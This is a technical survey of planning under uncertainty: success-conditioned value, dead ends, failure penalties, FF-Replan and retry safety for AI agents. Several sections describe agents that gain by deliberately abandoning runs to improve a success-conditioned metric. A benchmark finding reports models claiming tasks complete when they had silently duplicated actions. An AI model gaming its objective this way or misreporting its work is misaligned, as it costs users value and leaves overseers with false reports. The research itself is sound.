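| 5 | 0.516 | 2.09 | 1.08 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the average will gamble four times, and so fail in almost half of all runs. The fourth gamble lowers the chance of success by about three percentage points and raises the average by less than 0.01.

These rewards include nothing for reaching the goal itself. If the goal is worth more than 1, success-weighted value is highest when the agent chooses α at once. Value given success is still highest with four gambles, because the goal's worth adds the same amount to every policy's average.

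To see why the agent stops at r + 2, let a be the highest average that any policy achieves. A successful run helps the average only by the amount its reward exceeds a. An agent in s₂ that has collected n can stop now, which contributes n − a, or gamble once more and then stop, which contributes ½ × (n + 1 − a). Stopping is at least as good once n reaches a + 1. Since a is only slightly greater than r, the first whole number that is at least a + 1 is r + 2.

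### Memory, infinite averages and lost branches

Baier and colleagues draw three consequences from the example. The first is that the agent needs memory. State s₂ offers the same two actions with the same prospects on every visit, but the best policy is to gamble on the first r + 2 visits and stop on the next, so the agent has to count its visits. In an ordinary Markov decision process where every policy eventually reaches the goal, an agent can maximise expected reward without counting, because some policy with one fixed action for each state is always among the best.

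The second consequence is that the average reward over successful runs may have no maximum. Suppose the agent starts in s₂ instead of tossing the coin. If it gambles n times and then chooses α, every successful run has a reward of n, so the average is also n. More gambling raises this average without limit, while the chance of success falls towards zero. With 20 gambles, the average is 20 and the agent succeeds about once in a million runs. If the agent starts from the coin toss, the average stays bounded because half of all runs go through s₁ and succeed with a reward of r.

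The third and oddest consequence is that once the agent is in s₂, the reward at s₁ still determines how many times it should gamble, even though it can never get to s₁. If r is 0 it should gamble twice, and if r is 100 it should gamble 102 times, which makes success from s₂ practically impossible. The same thing happens in the earlier case of the troubled runs. The agent quits a run that would cost 100 because trouble-free runs cost 10. If trouble-free runs cost 150 instead, it would finish the troubled runs and quit the others, even though the troubled runs would still cost 100.

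A maximum of this kind can still be useful for analysing a system. Baier and colleagues mention the longest expected running time of a program, given that it finishes, and the highest expected repair cost, given that a particular failure occurs. An engineer calculates these to learn how bad things could get, with no intention of following the policy that leads to them.

Finding the best policy is also hard. For ordinary expected reward, when the agent is sure to reach the goal, standard methods solve a set of equations and inequalities with one unknown per state, and the work grows at a manageable rate. For the conditional average, Baier and colleagues found an efficient way to check whether the maximum is finite. But they proved that deciding whether the maximum exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate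 amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Baier and colleagues' method for finding the best policy takes exponential time in the worst case, so a slightly larger problem may take twice as long. The size of the rewards also affects the difficulty, because an agent that has to gamble r + 2 times must be able to count that far.

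### Success first, cost second

Planning researchers had a practical reason to average over successful runs. The stochastic shortest path problem, the standard model for reaching a goal at minimal cost, defines the best policy as the one with the lowest expected cost. It assumes that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. But many real problems have dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. If costs keep accumulating forever in a dead end and every policy has some chance of ending up in one, then every policy has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to rank them.

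*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposed first finding the policies with the highest probability of success, then choosing the one whose successful runs have the lowest cost. This rule is lexicographic, meaning that cost matters only when policies tie on probability of success. The agent can no longer gain by quitting, because quitting lowers its chance of success. In the example of the troubled runs, it finishes every run.

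His example shows what can go wrong without such a rule, even if the average includes failed runs. One policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and has an expected cost of 1.1 over all runs. Another begins with an action that has a cost of −1 but leads to a dead end with probability 0.9. This policy succeeds with probability 0.05 and has an expected cost of −0.9, a net gain. Staying in the dead end adds no cost, so an agent using the standard criterion chooses the second policy, while one using the lexicographic rule chooses the first.

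Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, recommended the same order of priorities for cases where failure is infinitely bad. Their example is a team planning to climb Mount Everest. If a climber's death counts as infinitely bad, every route has an infinite expected cost, because any route could be fatal. The natural aim is then to minimise the chance of a fatal accident first and the expense second.

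Teichteil-Königsbuch's rule ignores the cost of failed runs. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time and have the same cost when they succeed, but one incurs a cost of 5 before failing and the other 500. The rule ranks them equally. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017) also puts the probability of success first, but then minimises expected cost over all runs, including costs incurred before a dead end, so it ranks the first policy higher.

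Under both versions, the agent may give up any amount of value for a tiny gain in safety. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) illustrates this with a person who wants to cross a river. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe. The person can also walk part of the way and swim, with a 20% chance at each stroke of drifting one position towards a waterfall. Swimming from further upstream is safer because there is more room to drift. But the danger, even when negligible, is never zero, so a person who puts success first always walks the full 10,000 metres. Freire and Delgado proved that the loss of value can be arbitrarily large and the gain in safety arbitrarily small.

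### Charging for failure

Most people would accept a small risk to avoid a very long walk. One way to let an agent do the same is to assign a finite penalty, D, to failure and minimise expected cost over all runs. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and only remembers on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time. A regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the reasonable choice.

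This amounts to ranking by full expected value, where D is how much more reaching the goal is worth than failing. For the troubled runs, finishing costs 55 on average and quitting costs 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × D, so finishing costs less if D is above 100, the same condition as before.

Kolobov and colleagues noticed that a state with some chance of reaching the goal can appear worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and the only available action costs 1.01, has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the 100 for a dead end. Raising D doesn't remove the paradox, because an action with a slightly higher cost recreates it. They solve this by letting the agent deliberately give up in any state at a cost of D, which it does only when the expected cost of continuing is at least that much.

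Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, argue that penalties can produce a "failure-seeking bias". In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route costs 5 for the first step, after which the agent fails with probability 0.6. If it survives, it reaches the goal at a total cost of 25. With a penalty of 10, the expected cost of the risky route is

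0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

The planner therefore takes the risky route, which fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. Its failures lower the average cost because they happen early and incur little cost.

The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on a very low penalty. With a penalty above about 11.67, the safe route would cost less. If failing really costs only 10, the agent should give up at the start, because both routes cost more than that. Under Kolobov and colleagues' rule, it would. In Roche and colleagues' example, the agent can give up only after reaching a dead end, so it looks for one. The bias is a practical danger because designers often add a penalty just to keep the expected cost finite, without considering how bad failure would be.

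The penalty D is hard to choose. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, notes that the relationship between the penalty and the resulting chance of failure is unclear. Freire and Delgado proved that for any two policies with different chances of success, a large enough penalty favours the safer one, but that no single penalty does so in every problem. For example, one policy might succeed with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If failed runs cost nothing besides the penalty, D must exceed 89,911 for the safer policy to be preferred. If all the costs were ten times higher, D would have to be ten times higher too.

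The penalty is still used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error without knowing the probabilities in advance. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) introduced a learning method with a finite penalty and another called Dual Dyna-Q. On grid navigation and symbolic planning tasks with dead ends, these methods reached the goal reliably and did much better than standard methods, including ones that discount later costs.

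### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), replaces the penalty with a bonus and limits how much cost can matter. The utility of a run is

u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

where C is the total cost of the run. The function u falls as the cost rises, but always stays between a lowest and a highest value. The agent maximises the average utility over all its runs, so failed runs count too. If K is greater than the gap between the highest and lowest values of u, any successful run is better than any failed one. An agent that can finish for certain will then never quit, however much trouble it meets.

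The agent may still prefer a policy with a lower chance of success if it is cheap enough. K determines how far this can go. Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1, and compare the two policies with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89. The safer policy scores at least 0.90 × K, even if its costs are so high that u is 0. The riskier one scores at most 0.89 × (1 + K), since u can't exceed 1 and a failed run counts as having the worst possible cost. The safer policy is therefore sure to win if

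0.90 × K > 0.89 × (1 + K)

which means that K must be above 89. The costs of 1,000 and 1 don't appear in this calculation, so the guarantee holds whatever the costs are.

A smaller K may also be enough, depending on u. If u(C) = e^(−0.1C), a cost of 1,000 has almost no utility and a cost of 1 has a utility of about 0.90. The safer policy then scores higher if K is above about 80.5. If u falls a thousand times more slowly, a cost of 1,000 still has a utility of about 0.90, and K only has to exceed about 7.6. Someone still has to choose u, which sets how much cost matters, and this choice can change the result as much as K does.

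GUBS agents need a memory too, because u is curved. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), raising the cost from 0 to 10 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.37, but raising it from 50 to 60 lowers it by only about 0.004. The bonus for success stays the same, so an agent that has spent 50 has little reason to save money and a strong reason to avoid failure. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) proves that with an exponential u there is a level of spending beyond which the best policy gives success priority over cost. It seems odd that money already spent can lead an agent to take a long, safe route it would have refused at the start. But its choice depends only on what it has spent and what can still happen, not on branches it can no longer reach, so a planner can work backwards from the end of the task.

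Users are more likely to know what chance of success they need than what value of K to set. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derived a formula that converts one into the other. Suppose the user wants a success probability of at least 0.9, and the safest policy is certain to succeed, with an average utility of 0.3 before the bonus. Suppose also that no policy has an average utility above 0.8 over its successful runs, and that the lowest possible utility is 0. A policy that succeeds less than 90% of the time scores less than 0.9 × (0.8 + K), and the safest policy scores 0.3 + K. The safest policy beats all such policies if K is above

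(0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.2

Any K above 4.2 therefore guarantees the 0.9. The 0.8 is usually hard to calculate, so it is replaced with the utility of the best conceivable path to the goal, which is at least as high. This makes K larger than necessary.

They tested the formula on a small version of the river problem. The policies always met the required chance of success, but they were more cautious than the best policies that met it. At the strictest settings, an agent that had walked to the last row before the bridge always went on to the bridge instead of swimming, because it had already built up enough cost for safety to come first. Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, extended the tests to aircraft routing and to a block-stacking task in which blocks can explode. Their method had a much lower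 cost than putting success first, and it avoided the bias towards failure of a method that lets the agent give up at no cost.

### A floor on the success rate

A more direct approach is to keep the average over successful runs but reject any policy whose success probability is below a chosen minimum. Otsubo posed this problem and solved an approximation of it. Roche and colleagues solved it exactly for tasks with whole-number costs and a fixed budget, where exceeding the budget counts as failure.

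They argue for leaving out the cost of failed runs because it often has no practical meaning. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire. The operator wants to know how many drones arrive and how fast. A floor also lets the operator control the success rate directly, unlike K or D.

The best policy again depends on what the agent has already spent. In one of Roche and colleagues' examples, the agent can choose between two actions. The patient action costs 5, reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and otherwise lets the agent try again. The hasty action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Suppose the floor on the success probability is 0.8. If the agent tries the patient action up to seven times, then the hasty one if all seven fail, it succeeds with probability 0.81 and its successful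 runs cost 24.3 on average. An agent without a memory could choose between the two actions at random, with the same probabilities each time. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to choose the patient action about 91% of the time, and its successful runs would cost 26.0 on average.

To find the best policy, their algorithm starts with a guess at the average cost and scores each successful run by how far its cost is above or below the guess. Failed runs score 0. An adjustable bonus for success keeps the policy's chance of success at or above the floor. The algorithm then replaces the guess with the average that the resulting policy achieves, and repeats until the guess and the average match.

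Sometimes the result is a mixture of two policies, and the agent picks one at random before it starts. If one policy succeeds 75% of the time and the other 95%, using the second in a quarter of runs gives an average success rate of exactly 80%. The 80% floor therefore applies to the average over many runs, and in the other three quarters of runs the agent follows the policy that succeeds only 75% of the time.

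Roche and colleagues tested their method on 16 problems. Seven were river crossings, and nine involved driving a car on a grid where tyres may go flat and the shortest route has few or no spares. They compared their method with one that puts success first and one that combines a penalty for failure with a floor. For each problem, they tried 20 floors and measured how much lower the cost of successful runs was than under the success-first policy.

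| Problems | Average saving, penalty with a floor | Average saving, Roche and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Car with flat tyres | 0–7% | 10–23% |
| River crossing | 0–40% | 23–50% |

The largest saving on any problem was about 60%. Neither of the other methods is designed to minimise the average cost of successful runs, so it isn't surprising that they do worse on this measure. Roche and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that no existing planner optimises for what operators want in such cases.

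The savings also look better than they are, because the floors were spread evenly over the range and many were far lower than most operators would accept. In one of the car problems, the success-first policy always reaches the goal, at an average cost of 47.1. With a floor of 0.02, the new method lowers the average cost to 28.4, but the car reaches the goal in only 2% of runs. The penalty method has an average cost of 39.8 at the same success rate.

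At every floor in that problem, the new method's success rate was close to the minimum allowed. The floor limits how often the agent fails deliberately, but the agent still has a reason to fail up to that limit. Suppose the agent that meets trouble in half its runs has a floor of 0.9. It can quit a fifth of the troubled runs and still meet the floor, which lowers the average cost of its successful runs from 55 to 50. If the goal is worth 200, this reduces the full expected value from 145 to 135.

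A floor also does not distinguish between harmless failures and disastrous ones. With a floor of 0.7, the coding agent in the first example would reorganise the live database, because that option has the highest value given success of those that meet the floor. Storing common answers has a higher full expected value and does no harm if it fails.

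## When an agent can plan as if its actions will succeed

An agent that ranks policies by value given success can gain by failing, because a failed run ends and drops out of the average. But many failures don't end the run. If a web page doesn't load, the agent can load it again, losing only a few seconds. An agent that can keep trying will succeed sooner or later, so ranking actions by their value if they succeed may work well. How well it works depends on how much the agent loses with each failure and whether it notices the failure.

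### Retrying until an attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leaves everything as it was. Here v is the worth of success before subtracting the cost of the attempts, since nobody knows in advance how many the agent will need. Let W be the value of retrying until success. The agent pays c for an attempt. With probability p it gets v, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, with a prospect worth W:

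W = −c + p × v + (1 − p) × W

Solving for W gives

W = v − c/p

The agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so c/p is the average total cost. Compare option A, with v = 100 and p = 0.2, and option B, with v = 80 and p = 0.9:

| Cost per attempt | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A, retrying until success | B, retrying until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 70 | 90 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 50 | 68.9 |

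If the agent has only one attempt, B is far better at either cost. If it can retry and each attempt costs 2, A is better, which matches the ranking by v alone. If each attempt costs 10, B is better, because A takes five attempts on average, for a total of 50. With retries, B becomes the better choice once an attempt costs more than about 5.1.

The formula can also be written as W = (p × v − c) / p, which is the expected value of a single attempt divided by p. Retrying therefore never makes an action worthwhile if a single attempt isn't. For actions already worth trying, retrying multiplies that value by 1/p, so the proportional gain is largest for actions that seldom succeed.

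The agent also needs enough time to retry. If it can make at most n attempts, the value is W × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), where 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt subtracts 2 from the value and the agent can make three, A is worth about 44 and B still about 78. A overtakes B only if the agent can make at least nine attempts.

All this assumes that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose instead that A has a success probability of 0.2 because the agent's password has a one in five chance of being valid. If the first attempt fails, every further attempt with the same password will fail and waste another 2. An error in the agent's estimate of p also carries over into c/p.

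### Failures that cannot be undone

Now suppose that each attempt also has a probability q of an irreversible failure worth f, after which the agent can't try again. This q is part of 1 − p, so the chance of a harmless failure is 1 − p − q. The value of retrying becomes

W = −c + p × v + q × f + (1 − p − q) × W

and therefore

W = (p × v + q × f − c) / (p + q)

With c = 2, q = 0.05 and f = −200, A is worth (20 − 10 − 2) / 0.25 = 32 and B is worth (72 − 10 − 2) / 0.95, or about 63. The risk per attempt is the same for both, but A needs more attempts, so its chance of ending in irreversible failure is q / (p + q) = 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, compared with about 5% for B. A loses its advantage when the risk per attempt is just over 1%.

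Value given success is therefore a good guide when failures do little harm and can be undone, and when the agent can notice them and has time to try again. Web research nearly meets these conditions, since a failed search leaves the web as it was and the agent gets an error message. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions by searching and reading web pages. At first, an invalid tool call or a badly formatted output ended the run with no reward. Letting the agent recover from such errors and continue made it more accurate. This was one of four changes that together raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 61.4% to 71.1%.

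### FF-Replan

A well-known example of planning as if actions will succeed is FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Most entrants modelled the problems as Markov decision processes and reasoned about the probabilities, but FF-Replan ignored them. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) explained how the planner worked and called it a strawman that they hoped others would soon beat.

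FF-Replan replaces every action that has uncertain results with actions whose results are certain. It then runs FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, on the new problem and follows the resulting plan. If something unexpected happens, it runs FF again from the new situation.

A planner can remove chance in two ways. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action. For example, if a robot that tries to pick up a block sometimes drops it on the table, the later version lets the planner choose between "pick up the block" and "drop the block on the table", even though the robot can't control which one happens.

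The difference matters when success is unlikely. In one of the 2004 problems, a traveller has to complete each step of a journey with an action that rarely works but can be repeated. The winning version planned around the most likely outcome, which is that nothing happens, so it found no plan that reached the goal and failed in all 30 trials. The later version planned as if the action would work, tried again whenever it didn't, and succeeded in all 30 trials.

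FF-Replan also did well at stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failure can delay the agent but never makes the goal unreachable. It did badly on several problems with dead ends. In one, a car can take a route with or without spare tyres, and a flat tyre with no spare ends the trip. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while one competitor succeeded every time. In another, putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys the block or table beneath it. The two versions succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 trials, but every other planner, including those that took account of the probabilities, failed every time.

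Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it hadn't officially entered. The table shows the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

| Type of problem | Dead ends | FF-Replan | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86 | 100 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 100 |
| Random | No | 100 | 65 |
| Zeno World | No | 100 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52 | 43 |
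| Drive | Yes | 71 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 51 | 54 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82 | 91 |

FF-Replan came first or second on every type of problem, and first on three of the five types with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues thought this was mainly because its rivals were too slow for the larger problems. The dead ends were also less of a threat than they seemed, because the exploding blocks problems were much easier than in 2004 and many of the tyre problems didn't require a careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky.

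These percentages don't show how many actions the successful trials took. In Blocksworld, FF-Replan averaged 73 actions per successful trial, about twice as many as the planner that solved every problem.

### Which problems defeat replanning

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out the conditions under which this approach loses to a planner that takes account of probabilities. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". The blogger treszkai, in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, gives an informal version of their three conditions:

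- there is more than one path to the goal;
- the agent's choices affect which path it takes;
- there is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently, at a point where either choice might still lead to the goal.

In a simple example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone is certain to put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker, but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe, because it has a 60% chance of success. A planner that can choose any possible outcome of an action also picks the climb, because that is the shortest plan.

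Little and Thiebaux considered a third conversion, which also turns each outcome into a separate action but penalizes unlikely outcomes. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the single most probable path to the goal. Calling for help then has no penalty, and the planner chooses it. But the planner can still choose the wrong action, because this conversion doesn't add up the probabilities of the different ways an action might succeed. Suppose one action has three outcomes that lead to the goal, each with probability 0.3, and another has only one, with probability 0.5. The planner chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

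A planner that can choose the outcome of each action may also miss some dead ends. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) explains that every dead end in this simplified problem is a dead end in the original, but not the reverse. The planner may therefore find a plan from a state where the original problem has no solution.

Without dead ends, the agent can keep trying, but it may still waste effort. *POrTAL* (2025), which introduces a robot planner that builds on FF-Replan, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table along the way. FF-Replan will generally go straight to the desk and come back to the table if the cup isn't there. Replanning works well when a wrong guess wastes little effort, as when a driver looks for a parking space one street at a time. *Efficient Parking Search using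 Shared Fleet Data* (2024) treats parking as often "probabilistically uninteresting" for this reason.

### Planners that prepare for failure

Later planners kept the speed of FF-Replan but took more account of possible failures. Yoon and colleagues themselves tried one simple improvement, which is to simulate each available action many times, with FF-Replan choosing the actions that follow, and average the results. The agent then chooses its next action using an estimate of expected value that includes failures. In the 2006 version of the exploding blocks problem, this did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

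Another approach, presented in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008), is to sample the outcomes of chance events, plan for that particular future, and repeat this many times. This planner outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. It can no longer choose which outcomes occur, but it still plans with advance information about them, which can make a situation look too good. If one of two doors hides a trap, for example, the plan for each sampled future opens the safe door, so the planner assigns no risk to having to choose.

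Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, in *RFF*, prepared backup plans before the agent starts. Their planner finds a path to the goal, identifies situations off that path that the agent could end up in by chance, and plans a path to the goal from each. It repeats this until simulations show that the probability of reaching a situation without a plan is below a chosen limit. The limit applies to the probability of having to replan, not of missing the goal. The 2008 version didn't handle dead ends.

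In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) let the designer choose how many surprises to plan for. They divide each action's outcomes into primary ones, which can happen any number of times, and exceptions, which the planner allows for at most k times in a run. The original FF-Replan has one primary outcome per action and k = 0. Setting k to 1 would be enough to reveal the danger of climbing down from the roof. In their experiments, allowing for exceptions, or for more than one primary outcome, could improve on FF-Replan's approach.

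Other researchers focused on dead ends. *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, by Camacho, Muise and McIlraith, presents a planner that avoids dead ends where it can. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, by Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), studies how to maximize the chance of success when some risk of a dead end is unavoidable. Both use the probability of reaching the goal as their objective. The alternative is to put a finite penalty on failure, but choosing that penalty is difficult, as already seen in goal planning.

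### When the agent cannot tell whether it failed

FF-Replan and its successors can see the result of every action. Software agents often can't, as when a payment request times out.

Suppose that making the payment is worth 100, paying twice does 150 worth of harm, and there is a 0.5 chance that the first request went through. If a second request is sure to work, sending it changes the expected value by 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so the agent would do better not to send it. If the agent can first check with certainty whether the payment went through, at a loss of 2, and retry only if it didn't, the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 48.

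The problem disappears if the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but sending a welcome message isn't. A service can make other actions idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. As AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains, the service recognises the label and returns its original response without repeating the action. In the payment example, the agent can then retry without checking and gain 50.

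Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes how the payment company's Ruby library automatically retries failed requests with an idempotency key. The library waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that many clients don't retry at once and overwhelm a server that is already having problems.

### Checking before retrying

If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the action took effect before retrying. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared an agent that retried at once with one that checked first and used keys. They ran each on two simulated office tasks, 25 times at each of three fault levels. At the highest level, when the task was to activate a customer's account, the agent that retried at once duplicated an action in 72% of runs and the one that checked first did so in 20%. The success rate rose from 64%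 to 100%. When the task was to record an invoice, duplicates fell from 76% of runs to 20%, although the agent that retried at once already succeeded in 96% of runs.

In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, versus 72% for one that checked and retried if necessary. The test was small, so the difference may be due to chance, but every retry can also cause a new problem.

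A check can mislead the agent too. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three situations in which an agent finds no result for a timed-out request: the request failed for good, it is still on its way, or it worked but the result isn't visible yet. A retry without a valid key duplicates the action in the last two situations. If all three were equally likely, retrying the payment would change the expected value by (1/3) × 100 − (2/3) × 150, or about −67, which is worse than before the check.

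*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how often this happens to current models. Nine models did tasks on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, where requests went wrong in different ways. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When a request had worked and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models did so in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again.

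The strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of those that had no key but could be looked up. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

Li also proved that no checking strategy can solve the problem if requests may be delayed for an unknown time. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same answer as it would if the network had lost the request. An agent that always finishes the task when a request is lost must send the request again at some point. If the request is only delayed, but for longer than the agent waits, the agent still sends it again and the action happens twice.

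Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is known and short. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every action, 94% of runs had the right result, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

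### Making repetition harmless

Keys also helped when Li left their use up to the models. The table gives the percentage of runs with duplicates for four models, first with the original services, only two of which accepted keys, and then with keys available for every action that needed one.

| What went wrong | Original services | Keys available throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Action worked but the reply was lost | 9 | 4 |
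| Action worked but the server reported an error | 21 | 6 |
| Request arrived late | 61 | 9 |
| Only part of a batch went through | 25 | 0 |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74 | 7 |

In the last case, the agent neither retries nor sees an error message, so it can prevent the problem only by attaching a key in advance. Among the late requests, Li counted 432 retries that reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or created a new one for the retry.

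A small change in wording can lead a model to use the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key for a timed-out request and also displayed an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when they called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before acting.

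With the first wording, Luna used the invalid key in 11 cases. Such a retry does no harm if the original request really failed, so Liu and colleagues score the agent's justification for retrying separately from the outcome.

Retries can also happen without the model's knowledge, because many software libraries resend failed requests automatically. When Li added this behaviour without keys, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The models usually didn't notice the duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one. They were no more careful with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. They repeated these without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, though the difference could be due to chance.

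### Faulty responses that look normal

An agent can also receive a wrong response. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete responses, which often call for a retry, from inconsistent ones, which look normal but contradict other information. An agent that suspects a response is inconsistent should compare it with an independent source.

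One experiment used customer-service tasks from a shop simulation and replaced one order record with an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. It compared the next action that a small model, Qwen3-8B, was most likely to take after seeing the replacement with its choice after seeing the correct record. Excluding tasks in which the model's original choice had been almost certain, the error message changed the choice in 15 of 22 tasks, the false status in 6 of 20, and the wrong payment method in none of 16. With the wrong payment method, the model had no reason to retry because it had no sign that anything had failed.

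## How agents combine an action's usefulness with its chance of success

A robot that takes requests in ordinary language has to estimate how much each action would help and how likely the action is to work. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that Google researchers built for a kitchen robot. SayCan got these two estimates from different models and multiplied them.

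### SayCan

The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". If a user said "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model on its own might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if there was none in the room. SayCan used the language model only to score the skills on the list. The model gave the probability that each description would come next in a plan for the request, and Ahn and colleagues treated this as the chance that the skill was the right next step.

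A second model, called a value function, used the camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would complete each skill. Its training reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward was the probability of success. "Pick up the apple" scored low when no apple was in view. SayCan multiplied the two scores and ran the skill with the highest product. It then added that skill to the plan and scored the list again, repeating this until "done" had the highest product.

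The product follows from one assumption. Let p be the chance that the robot completes a skill, and u the chance that completing it makes progress on the request. Then

chance of progress = p × u + (1 − p) × (chance of progress if the skill fails)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the last term is 0. This leaves p × u, a success-weighted value with u in place of v.

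SayCan attempted 101 requests in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged whether the skills it chose would fulfil each request, and then whether the robot fulfilled it. SayCan chose the right skills for 84% of requests, compared with 67% when it ranked skills by the language model's score alone. The gap was widest on 11 requests that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where SayCan chose the right skills for 64% and the language model's score alone did so for 18%. Another method without a value function let the language model write a plan freely and matched each step to the most similar skill. It chose the right skills for 74% of all 101 requests.

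The figures above measure only planning. The full system carried out 74% of the requests in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. Ahn and colleagues didn't report how many the robot would have carried out without the value function.

### Robot planning since SayCan

SayCan scored one skill at a time, so it could choose a skill that was likely to work but made the next one harder. Suppose a robot has to pick up a hook and use it to pull a block within reach. One grip on the hook succeeds with probability 0.95 but leaves only a 0.2 chance of then pulling the block. Another succeeds with probability 0.85 and leaves a 0.9 chance. The first grip has a higher chance of success on its own, but the chance of completing both steps is 0.19 with the first and about 0.77 with the second.

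*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplied the chances of success of each skill in a sequence and adjusted details such as the grip to maximize the product. The planner also checked whether the plan would reach the goal, because a plan that moves only one of two dirty dishes to the sink can score well without finishing the job. It solved 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models.

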